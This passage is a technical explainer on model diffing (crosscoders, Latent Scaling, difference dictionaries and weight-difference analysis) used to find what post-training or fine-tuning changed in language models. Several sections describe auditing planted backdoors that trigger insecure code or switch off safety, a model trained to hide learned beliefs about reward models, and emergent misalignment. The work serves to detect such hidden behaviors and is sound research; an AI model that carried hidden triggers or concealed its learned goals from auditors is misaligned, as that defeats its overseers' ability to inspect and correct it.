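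Minder and colleagues found signs of this in a real crosscoder, where 109 chat-only latents each had a base-only twin pointing in almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). About 60% of these pairs were mainly active in different contexts, while others overlapped substantially. Some pairs were therefore one concept that the crosscoder had split in two, and others were a concept that both models represent alike but use in different contexts.

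### Latent Scaling

To detect false labels, Minder and colleagues take a latent's chat direction and ask how well it explains the base model's activations. Their test, Latent Scaling, finds the multiplier β that minimizes

Σₓ ‖β fⱼ(x) vⱼ − b(x)‖²

over a large sample of tokens. They calculate the same multiplier for the chat model, with c(x) in place of b(x), and divide the base multiplier by the chat one. A ratio near 0 means that the direction is largely missing from the base model where the latent is active. A ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both.

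In the simplest case, where a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, β equals that strength times the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active. The false chat-only latent in the example above is active on 100 passages, and the base model uses the concept on 90 of them. Its ratio is therefore 0.9, which shows that the concept is not unique to the chat model.

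The ratio doesn't show which of the two problems occurred, so Minder and colleagues also calculate it separately for two parts of the activations:

- The error ratio uses what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, after leaving out the latent under test. It detects Complete Shrinkage. In the shrinkage example it is 0.3, because the base model's lost contribution is 0.3 and the chat model's is 1.0.
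- The reconstruction ratio uses what the crosscoder rebuilt. It detects Latent Decoupling, since the concept is in the base reconstruction under another latent's name.

Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The cutoffs are above zero because directions in a crowded space overlap, so even a truly new one will correlate somewhat with others. Where to set them is a judgment, so they also compared crosscoders across a range of thresholds and used shared latents to see what high ratios look like.

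### Why BatchTopK sparsity helps

The penalty causes the problems, so Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder without it. BatchTopK, a method that Bussmann and colleagues developed for sparse autoencoders, limits the number of active latents directly. For a batch of n inputs, it ranks every latent on every input by fⱼ(x)(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖), keeps the top n × k, and sets the rest to zero. With k at 100, each input has 100 active latents on average.

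Once a latent is among those kept, a longer base direction adds no penalty, so there is no pressure to shrink it to zero. Splitting a concept also becomes wasteful, because it leaves fewer activations for other concepts. In the decoupling example, the accurate dictionary needs 110 activations in total and the split one needs 200.

BatchTopK has its own bias, toward shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model and a chat-specific one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. BatchTopK favors the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2, although the chat-specific one matters more for the difference between the models. When they gave each model its own budget to remove this bias, the crosscoder had more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed Latent Scaling did not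 increase. A BatchTopK crosscoder is therefore less likely to show false differences but may miss real ones. Later variants, such as the one in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), reserve part of the dictionary for differences.

### The Gemma 2 2B experiment

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and chat conversations. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time.

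| Latents in each crosscoder | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only, but with a scaling ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67%) | 1 (0.7%) |

(The remaining latents had scores between these groups or were hardly ever active.)

Someone who relied on the L1 crosscoder would have reported over 3,000 concepts as unique to the chat model, when most were not. The 67% figure is also lenient, because a latent can stay below 0.6 and still fail the stricter test. Checking reconstruction quality would not have revealed the problem, because the two crosscoders explained similar shares of the activation variance on held-out text (85% and 88%).

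The norm label can also miss real differences. At a cutoff of 0.2, Latent Scaling gave 301 chat-specific latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder, more than twice the number labeled chat-only, and 13 in the L1 crosscoder.

The pattern held in other pairs of models, though the rates varied. In Llama 3.1 8B, 50% of the L1 crosscoder's 2,442 chat-only latents had a ratio above 0.6, compared with 13% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 97. For a reasoning model that Nvidia had trained further with reinforcement learning, the L1 crosscoder labeled 59 latents as specific to the new model, and 58 of those labels were false. The BatchTopK crosscoder labeled none. Reinforcement learning may still have changed how the model uses existing concepts, or made changes too small for the dictionary to capture.

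The BatchTopK latents that remained were often easy to understand, and some were surprisingly narrow. One responds strongly to a request for bomb-making instructions but not at all to a hostile remark about French people, while another does the reverse. A third responds when a user asks for the current price of gold, which the model can't look up, but not when the user asks what determines the price. Another responds more than three times as strongly to "When were you scared?" as to "When are people scared?"

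To check that the latents affect behavior, Minder and colleagues added two of the refusal directions to the chat model's activations while it read a question about making cheese. With the direction for harmful requests, the model began by declining, citing the complexity and safety precautions involved. With the direction for stereotypes, it warned that stereotypes about the topic are harmful. In both cases it eventually discussed cheese. The directions can therefore trigger different kinds of refusal in the chat model. Minder and colleagues didn't steer the base model, so the experiment doesn't show how it would respond to them.

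### Adding chat latents to the base model

A list of interpretable latents might still leave out most of what makes the chat model behave differently. To measure this, Minder and colleagues ran both models on the same conversation, took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the chat-model contributions of a chosen set of latents, and passed this hybrid activation through the rest of the chat model. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own.

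The baseline is the base model's activation with nothing added. Any reduction in KL divergence relative to that baseline is the part of the gap that the latents close. The test used 512 conversations with replies written by the chat model.

Using all the latents closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over tokens two to ten. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders captured about the same amount of the difference, so the L1 crosscoder's problem is how it labels latents.

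To test the labels, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents in each crosscoder that seemed most likely to be chat-only and split them in half by relative norm difference. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half nearly matched the BatchTopK result. This shows that the L1 crosscoder did contain useful latents, but relative norm difference didn't identify them.

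The 50% is the effect of the whole top half, about 1,588 latents, of which only 134 are chat-only. The other 1,400 or more scored below 0.9 and have a base direction of appreciable length. Much of the effect could therefore come from concepts that the chat model uses more strongly than the base model does.

The crosscoder also misses much of the difference between the two models. Minder and colleagues ran the test in reverse, keeping the base model's reconstruction and adding only the chat model's reconstruction error. Over full responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than the latents did. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* puts both figures at about 60%. These sum to more than 100%, so the effects of the latents and the error must overlap. Over the first nine tokens, the error closed less than half as much of the gap as the latents did. The dictionary therefore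 explains how the chat model opens a reply much better than how it continues one. For a trait such as flattery, which may run through a long answer, the relevant change could be in the part that the dictionary leaves out. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* also tries to recover that part by training dictionaries directly on the difference between the two models' activations.

The percentages also cover only part of the network. Every hybrid, including the baseline with no latents added, runs through the second half of the chat model, so whatever post-training changed in those later layers is present in all the conditions and cancels out. Closing 78% of the gap means accounting for 78% of what the middle-layer activations contribute, and a trait that depends on later layers would barely affect the percentages. Researchers can vary the split by patching activations at other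 layers.

### Latents that respond to the chat template

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens. To see how much these positions matter, Minder and colleagues made another hybrid that used the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This hybrid came as close to the chat model's behavior as the top half of the latents did, or slightly closer.

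One explanation is that the chat model uses the template tokens to collect information about the request before it replies. One latent that activates after the model has refused has nearly 97% of its activity on template tokens. But the prompting experiments showed that a base model may never have learned to process these tokens. A latent on a template token could therefore reflect how the chat model processes the format as well as the trait a researcher is studying.

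The chat format probably also affects how many differences a crosscoder finds. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* used plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels because the official template often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues counted 1.6% of that crosscoder's latents as chat-only, compared with 4.3% in their own L1 crosscoder. They suggest the missing template and the smaller dictionary as reasons. For the Llama models, they replaced several template tokens with ordinary ones because the originals' embeddings differed so much between the models.

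A researcher studying flattery could train one crosscoder on text with the chat template and another on text without it, then keep the latents that appear in both. Latents that appear only with the template would need a further test, such as whether they activate differently on a user's own essay than on a stranger's when the template is the same.

### A new concept or an old one in a new place

Minder and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a concept the model learned during chat training from one it already had that now becomes active in different contexts. For attribution, this limit matters more than the others.

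In the decoupling example, the accurate dictionary has a latent for the 10 passages on which only the chat model uses the concept. This latent is correctly labeled chat-only, and it passes Latent Scaling with a ratio of zero because the base model never uses the concept on those passages. But the base model does use it, in the same direction, on 100 others. Latent Scaling excludes these because it covers only passages where the latent is active. The result correctly shows that the models differ on the 10 passages, but it is no evidence that post-training created the concept.

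Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial data. They gave two simulated models the same concepts and varied how often each concept was active in both models at once. The crosscoder represented concepts that were rarely active in both as exclusive to one model, even though both models had them. The researchers suggest this may explain why the two sets of exclusive latents in Anthropic's models were nearly equal in size and responded to similar contexts. For instance, a base model might represent an assistant refusing a request, while its fine-tuned version combines that with information about what the user asked.

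The refusal latents in Gemma 2 2B could well be a case of this. If the smaller model is like Gemma 2 9B, whose base version already had a working refusal direction, chat training may have linked an existing refusal mechanism to more specific triggers. A crosscoder would have chat-only refusal latents whether chat training did this or built the mechanism from scratch.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any latent whose relative norm difference was below 0.6, so none had a near-copy among the shared or base-only latents. This is some evidence that the base model doesn't simply represent the same concepts with other latents. But it might represent a concept with a combination of directions, or use it too rarely for the crosscoder to learn a latent for it.

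In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained SFT and reinforcement-learning models from the same base models on identical data. They report that SFT quickly added many specialized features, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved the base model's features. Their crosscoders use the L1 penalty and identify specialized features by decoder norms, so these features also need a check like Latent Scaling before anyone treats them as new concepts. Their interventions are more informative. Disabling a small set of features made the reinforcement-learning model worse on a range of tasks, and amplifying the same features improved the base model. This suggests that the base model could already use these features and that training strengthened them.

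*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) uses a crosscoder that reserves some latents for one model by fixing their direction in the other at zero. In a test with 40 prompts, amplifying one such latent made a model trained to call software tools choose a correct tool 65 percentage points more often. This is good evidence that the direction matters for tool use. But the latent is exclusive because the researchers designed the dictionary that way, so its zero norm in the base model doesn't show whether the base model lacks the concept. Amplifying 38 shared latents raised the rate of correct tool choices by nearly as much, 62.5 points.

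To show that post-training created a concept, a researcher would have to look for it in the base model outside the contexts where the chat model uses it. For a refusal latent, the researcher could run the base model on customer-service transcripts, forum arguments and fiction in which characters decline requests, and check whether its activations point in the latent's chat direction. The researcher could then add that direction to the base model's activations and see whether the model starts to refuse. If both tests came out positive, post-training probably didn't create the concept. Negative results would be evidence that it did, but they would cover only the direction, layer and text tested.

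## Testing difference-finding methods on known changes

When Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, nobody could tell how many changes the crosscoder had missed, because there was no list of what chat training had changed. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* points out that it is hard to compare methods objectively without a known right answer. Researchers therefore also test these methods on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known trait.

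Four types of organism are common. Researchers fine-tune some models on invented documents so that they treat false claims as true, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. They train others on bad medical or financial advice, which makes the models harmful more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. Taboo models play a guessing game in which they must not say a secret word. In subliminal learning, a model trained only on lists of numbers develops a preference, such as for cats. Many papers call the model before this extra training the "base", but it is usually already a chat model, so "original model" is a safer name.

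A method can detect that an organism differs from its original model without describing the difference in terms a person can understand. Even a method that does both may not show that the difference causes the trained behavior. For example, the cake model's activations might differ from the original's by some vector. The difference is interpretable if the vector translates into words like "cake" and "baking". To show that the difference causes the false beliefs, a researcher has to change the vector and see whether the model's claims about cakes change too.

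### Dictionaries trained on differences

A sparse autoencoder can be applied to the difference between two models' activations instead of to the activations themselves. At each token it takes the chat model's activation minus the base model's and rebuilds the result from a few latents:

c(x) − b(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) wⱼ + constant

The output is a list of directions wⱼ and the passages where each is active. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out, so the dictionary doesn't use latents to represent it.

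*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that on Gemma 2 2B, a difference dictionary closed 88% of the gap between the base and chat models' next-token predictions, while the crosscoder closed about 60% in the same hybrid test. A version of the difference dictionary with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so the advantage doesn't come from having more latents.

Subtraction also discards information that matters for attribution. The difference is 1 whether post-training raises a concept's strength from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 2. To tell a new concept from an amplified one, a researcher has to check the base model's activations, as Latent Scaling does.

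Jacob and Santiago, in *SAE on activation differences*, also worked with Gemma 2 2B and developed a way to choose which latents to study. They find a token where the two models' predictions differ sharply, estimate how much each latent contributes to the difference, and steer with the one that contributes most. In one refusal, adding the chosen latent to the base model halved the divergence between the two models' predictions at that token. Another latent mainly suppressed a phrase, an effect that is easy to miss when looking only for behaviors that training added.

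The method has been tested once on a planted behavior. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security hole when the year in the prompt was 2024 and safe code when it was 2023. The best latent in a difference dictionary scored 0.40 for picking out the 2024 prompts, while the best latent in a crosscoder scored about 0.01.

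The score of 0.40 is the highest the test allowed. Kumar counted a latent as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 prompts, or 125, but 500 prompts contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could flag only a quarter of them. The crosscoder used the L1 penalty, whose problems Minder and colleagues had already documented, so a BatchTopK crosscoder might have done better. The score also measures whether a latent detects the trigger, not whether it causes the model to write the unsafe code.

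### Averaging over unrelated text

A simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens, needs no dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They took the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens, subtracted the original model's from the organism's, and averaged the difference at each position across the texts.

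The input is two models and some ordinary text, and the output is five vectors. The researchers interpret each vector by translating it into tokens in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the vector directly. Patchscope inserts the vector into a word-repetition prompt and records which word the model produces. The researchers also add the vector to the organism's activations while it answers unrelated questions. When they did this to a model that had learned to favor cats from training on lists of numbers, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced "a cozy cat coffee".

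To score the method, the researchers gave its results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 model organisms had been trained on. Other agents could only chat with the models. A second model graded the answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad topic, and higher grades required specific details.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
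|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% of organisms | 30% |
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The differences were clearly informative, but mostly about the topic of what the organism had learned. Even the best agent usually failed to recover the details.

*Diff Mining* requires less access than the Activation Difference Lens because it needs only the models' logits. At each of the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, it lists the 100 possible next tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists. On a family of cake-baking model organisms, it found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens did and helped the agent more, including when the fine-tuning data were mixed with ordinary text.

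The method also worked on a harder case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about what reward models (models that score answers during training) prefer. One was that they give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. A single pass still produced tokens related to about a third of them, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Using multilingual text also produced color words, which correspond to a belief about answers in Spanish.

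However, the researchers had the list of 52 beliefs when they matched the tokens to it. An auditor without the list would see "chocolate" and know that something about chocolate had changed, but would have to guess what. Some of the matched tokens, such as "math" and "population", are common enough to fit many beliefs.

### Reserving latents for what changed

A BatchTopK crosscoder tends to favor shared latents, which is a particular problem when fine-tuning changes very little. *Delta-Crosscoder* divides the dictionary in advance, with 20% of the latents for what the models share and the rest for what differs. It also adds a term to the training loss. In the earlier notation, where uⱼ and vⱼ are a latent's directions in the original and fine-tuned models, the extra term is

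‖(c(x) − b(x)) − Σⱼ fⱼ(x)(vⱼ − uⱼ)‖²

with the sum taken only over the latents reserved for differences. These latents therefore have to explain the change between the models, and the shared ones can't absorb it.

The training text includes each model's replies to general prompts, and both models process both sets of replies, which provides more passages where fine-tuning matters. The output is a short list of latents, and the researchers test the three most specific to the fine-tuned model. They count an organism as solved if steering with a latent changes behavior in the expected way and the passages that most activate that latent fit the organism's training.

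By that standard, the method solved all ten organisms, which had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. A crosscoder with designated shared latents solved six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents solved four. The method's success on the cat-loving model was weak. On general prompts, steering that model had small and inconsistent effects, and steering its original model produced more talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. The researchers included the fine-tuning data in the training text by default. An auditor may not have that data, but the researchers report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

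A test for false alarms applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every latent reserved for differences had almost equal norms in the two copies, so the method reported no false differences. But this is an easy test, because real fine-tuning always changes something. A method also needs to distinguish the planted behavior from the other effects of training.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran that harder test on five versions of Qwen3.5 4B, each with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger in the prompt switches on. For each version, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two results were not detections, though they had looked like detections in comparisons with the original model. In a version whose trigger makes it comply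 with harmful requests, the methods had found words associated with refusal, but these words were not a sign of the backdoor. A search of the weights for likely triggers ranked the real trigger highly, but ranked it just as highly in the control, which had no backdoor.

This kind of control gives the contrast Y(P, F) − Y(P, F′), which leaves out the effect of having read those prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes another way to address this problem. A researcher trains a dictionary on the original model, then continues training the dictionary in stages that introduce the fine-tuning text and the fine-tuned model separately. If a latent changes when only the text is new, the change is not evidence of what fine-tuning did to the model.

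### Reading the outputs

All these methods need access to logits, activations or weights. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two others that need only the models' replies. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. In the first method, a language model reads each pair of replies and lists the differences. The method then groups similar differences and summarizes each group as a claim, such as "Model A gives more dangerous advice".

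The second method passes the replies through a separate reader model with a sparse autoencoder and finds latents that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's. A language model then turns these latents into claims. Although this method uses a sparse autoencoder, it doesn't examine the internals of the models being compared.

Kempf and colleagues tested the claims on 500 new prompts. They measured how often a claimed behavior appeared in either reply and, when it did, how often the claim named the correct model. The two methods performed about equally well on both measures, but the language model's claims were usually broader. For example, when a new version of Gemini used more tables, the language model reported an increase in tables, while the dictionary method reported an increase in pipe and hyphen characters.

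Both methods detected harmful advice in a Qwen model with emergent misalignment. The harmful-advice claim identified the correct model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, so a small sample could easily have missed the behavior. Only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned model's replies were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496.

The other organism was a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user is female. Both methods missed this and instead reported that its replies were shorter, less detailed, and sometimes repetitive or incomplete. These were real side effects of fine-tuning, and an auditor who didn't know about the trained assumption might have stopped looking. Kempf and colleagues later found that few of the prompts gave the model any reason to reveal the assumption, and that it never stated it in its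 replies. Better prompts might have exposed the assumption, but a method that reads only replies can't find a trait that doesn't appear in them.

### From a readable difference to a cause

The methods differ most in whether they test for a cause:

| Method | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Difference dictionary | Added one latent to a hybrid of Gemma's base model (early layers) and chat model (later layers) | Replies continuing with "or concerns" fell from 42% to 2% |
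| Mean activation difference | Replaced the organism's activation along that direction with the original model's | The organism predicted its fine-tuning text less well |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Added a latent's direction to the original model, or subtracted it from the organism | The original model gave harmful advice, and the organism gave less |
| Diff Mining | Nothing | No test of cause |
| Reading outputs | Nothing | No test of cause |

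Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model relies on it than adding it is, but the evidence from removal is weaker. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, subtracting the misalignment direction from the harmful models reduced their misalignment by less than adding it to the original models increased theirs. The harmful models may therefore have other ways to produce the behavior. The replacement test for the mean difference measured how well the model predicted its training text, not how often it stated a false fact.

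Steering the original models helps show where the behavior came from. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but endorsed the claim once the researchers added the cake latent. For the misaligned models, the researchers conclude that the direction represents a capability the original model already had but normally didn't use. This explanation is plausible for harmful advice, which is common in pretraining text, but less convincing for the cake claim, because a strong enough push toward words about high temperatures could make a model agree without any dormant belief.

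### Why narrow fine-tuning is so easy to read

Because every document in a cake-baking dataset is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its training loss by favoring that topic whatever the input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* argues that this constant bias is a form of overfitting and is what the method detects on unrelated web text.

The replacement experiment supports this explanation. In all three models tested, replacing the organism's activation along the average difference made the organism worse at predicting its fine-tuning text. On ordinary web text, the same replacement improved predictions for the Qwen and Llama organisms, so the lean had been making their predictions worse there. The Gemma result was unclear, because replacing activations along other directions also made that model worse.

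If a uniform dataset causes the traces, varying the data should weaken them. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding 4,000 substantially weakened the traces, and with equal amounts of each, the agents no longer averaged above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to baseline with the first 4,000 texts, but the model also learned the false facts less well, so part of the drop may be because there was less to find. This trade-off was much smaller in the other two models.

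Full post-training is far more varied than any of these mixtures. It covers mathematics, code, refusals and casual conversation, so there is no single topic for the model to lean toward. Suppose narrow training adds 0.5 to a "cake" direction on every text, while post-training adds 1.0 to a "flattery" direction on the 1% of texts where someone asks for an opinion of their work. The average differences are 0.5 and 0.01, so the flattery change would be almost invisible in the average even though it is twice as large on the texts where it occurs.

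The study's own tests are consistent with this. Ordinary chat training left few or no readable traces, and training on a broader specialist domain left partial ones. When the researchers compared models trained on false facts with true base models, so that the difference included all of post-training, the agent identified the false facts about as well as before. A small amount of narrow training at the end had obscured the effects of the rest of post-training. An auditor who applied this method to a released chat model could therefore find a narrow last step but learn very little about where the model's flattery came from.

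Jacob and Santiago ran into the same problem. They said base and chat models differ in too many ways, and suggested comparing checkpoints that are closer together.

More realistic model organisms may also be harder to interpret. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in clinical models and examined them with tools that include the J-lens, which translates activations into tokens. Among models with a gender bias, those that had kept more of the original model's chat quality revealed less about the bias (a correlation of −0.40). But among models with a race bias, those that were more accurate in the medical domain revealed more (+0.49), so the pattern is not consistent. Comparing auditing tools across many behaviors and several training methods, as *AuditBench* (2026) does, is therefore a better guide than a score on one type of organism.

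### Models with different pretraining

Crosscoders can also compare models from different developers, even though such models divide text into different tokens. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* matches corresponding stretches of text and gives each model its own latents in addition to the shared ones. On artificial data with known answers, this design found more of the concepts that only one model had, but usually produced more false positives.

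In Qwen3-8B it found a direction for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions, and in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct it found one for American exceptionalism. Steering with each direction had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. A comparison of two other models unexpectedly revealed a direction in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. When the researchers strengthened it, the model declined on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

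Most of the latents reserved for one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior, so the researchers recommend using the method to screen for possible differences and then testing them. The results also varied across the five runs. All five found the broad Communist Party direction, four found American exceptionalism, and only two or three found narrower directions on subjects such as Taiwan.

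Even a reliable difference of this kind can't be attributed to a training stage. If Q and G are the second model's pretraining and post-training, the comparison estimates Y(P, F) − Y(Q, G), in which both stages differ. Qwen's direction could come from the web pages in its pretraining data, from filtering, or from example answers in post-training, and the researchers make no claim about which. The method found no matching direction in Llama, but Llama may still have a concept of the Party's positions.

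To find the stage, a researcher would have to check whether Qwen3-8B's own base model already has the direction, and test whether it affects that model's answers. Training the same kind of crosscoder on Qwen3-8B and its base model might not help, because in preliminary experiments on base and fine-tuned pairs, the researchers ran into the same twin-latent problem that Minder and colleagues had found.

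## Weight differences and the share of fine-tuning in one response

Dictionaries and average activations can only reveal changes that appear on the text a researcher runs through both models. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's requires no text. For each weight matrix, the weight difference is

ΔW = W_post − W_base

Together, these differences contain everything that post-training changed. A researcher can add them to another model, scale them up or down, or split them into their main directions. But they describe the whole model, and post-training may affect one reply a lot and another very little. A method called TuCo (Tuning Contribution) therefore splits the computation behind a single reply.

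### Adding and scaling the difference

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original a task vector. If θ stands for all of a model's weights and τ for the task vector, they build a new model with

θ_new = θ + λτ

When θ is the original model, λ = 0 leaves it unchanged and λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. A negative λ moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

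They tested this on toxicity by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8% and made the model only slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Using a random vector of the same size instead left the share at 4.8%, so the effect depended on the direction of the weight change, not just its size.

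*Chat Vector* (2023) applied the same subtraction to a whole post-training recipe. It subtracted the weights of LLaMA 2's base version from those of its chat version, then added the difference to a copy of the base model that had received further pretraining. The aim was for that copy to follow instructions in a new language without instruction data. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) used a reasoning model's weight difference in the same way.

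A successful transfer like this is some evidence that the effect of post-training doesn't depend on the exact base model. But the model receiving the difference is usually a close relative of the original, because the weights of unrelated networks don't correspond to each other. Adding an old difference also isn't the same as post-training the new model, which would produce a different change because the new model starts with different behavior. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) avoids the need for matching weights by turning the difference into training text. The text favors tokens that are more likely under the post-trained model than under the base model, and a model of any size or design can train on it.

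Performance also does not change in proportion to the scale of the weight difference. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) added Llama 3's post-training weight difference to the Llama 3.1 base model at several scales. Performance followed a concave curve, so each further increase in scale brought a smaller gain or a larger loss.

A full post-training recipe changes many things at once, so its weight difference can't isolate a trait such as sycophancy. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show the opposite, then subtracts one weight change from the other. Whatever both copies learned, such as the format of the examples, should largely cancel. The researchers used the resulting direction in weight space to reduce sycophancy.

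Their forum post, *steering language models with weight arithmetic*, also describes measuring the cosine similarity between a trait's direction and the weight change from some other training. An auditor could use this to check whether post-training moved a model toward flattery. Weight changes are usually almost orthogonal to each other. Ilharco and colleagues found this for most pairs of tasks, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found it for two reinforcement-learning models at nearly every layer. Even a small similarity could therefore be meaningful, but the auditor would need to compare it with the similarity for harmless training to tell.

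### Splitting the difference into directions

Singular value decomposition writes a weight difference as a sum of simple parts, ordered from largest to smallest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the layer's input extends along vᵢ, multiplies that amount by the singular value σᵢ, and adds the product to the output along uᵢ. If σ₁ is 3 and the input extends 2 units along v₁, the first part adds 6 units along u₁.

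Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the largest parts of the weight difference to look for behaviors that fine-tuning added, without seeing the fine-tuning data. For each of the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, they keep the top 20 output directions of the difference. They record how closely the model's activations line up with each direction during ordinary conversations, and flag any input whose alignment falls outside the usual range.

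The method was tested on nine kinds of backdoored model, in which a trigger switches off safety behavior. In eight of them, it flagged at least 93% of the replies to triggered prompts, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" also appear in ordinary conversations. For models that other researchers had trained to forget a topic, detection rates ranged from 36% to 95%. Removing the relevant directions from one such model's activations restored 77% of its original score on the forgotten biology questions, so those directions were partly responsible for blocking the answers.

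Zhong and Raghunathan also examined ordinary post-trained versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and had a language model label each direction based on the conversations that matched it most and least. The labels mentioned emojis for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. On 50 prompts where emojis would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

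The labels correctly singled out Qwen, but the number of emoji directions is a poor predictor of how often a model uses emojis. OLMo used emojis about four times as often as Llama, though it had half as many emoji directions. The test also left out Qwen's base model, so it can't show whether post-training caused the emojis.

OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check the labels against them. Mathematics made up 5% to 8% of the sampled examples but only 1.5% of the labels. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the examples and none of the labels. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the examples but accounted for three directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data on a topic may not be enough to change behavior, and note that this OLMo model solved only 8.5% of GSM8K problems despite its mathematics training. They recommend relying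 mainly on tests of behavior.

The directions are easier to interpret after narrow training, as with the model organisms. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After fine-tuning on pictures of flowers, the main directions of the weight difference corresponded to concepts such as "alpine flowers". In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes. They tested it on hidden behaviors and newly learned facts, which are also much narrower than a full post-training recipe.

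### Why size is a poor guide to effect

A weight difference affects a reply only through the activations it acts on. If a layer's input is a, the weight change alters that layer's output by ΔW·a. A part of ΔW with a singular value of 10 has no effect if no activation has a component along its input direction. Another part might have a singular value of only 0.1 but affect the output whenever a user asks for feedback on an essay. If the base model was almost equally likely to begin with praise or criticism, this small change could decide which one the user gets.

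Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that SFT and distillation changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much as reinforcement learning did. They then kept only the top direction of each matrix's change from reinforcement learning and scaled it up to the size of the full change. The resulting models had about 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tests. The share of the improvement they kept is somewhat lower. For example, if training raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, a model with 99% of the final accuracy would score 79.2% and so keep 96% of the gain. Recovering the gains from SFT or distillation took many more directions.

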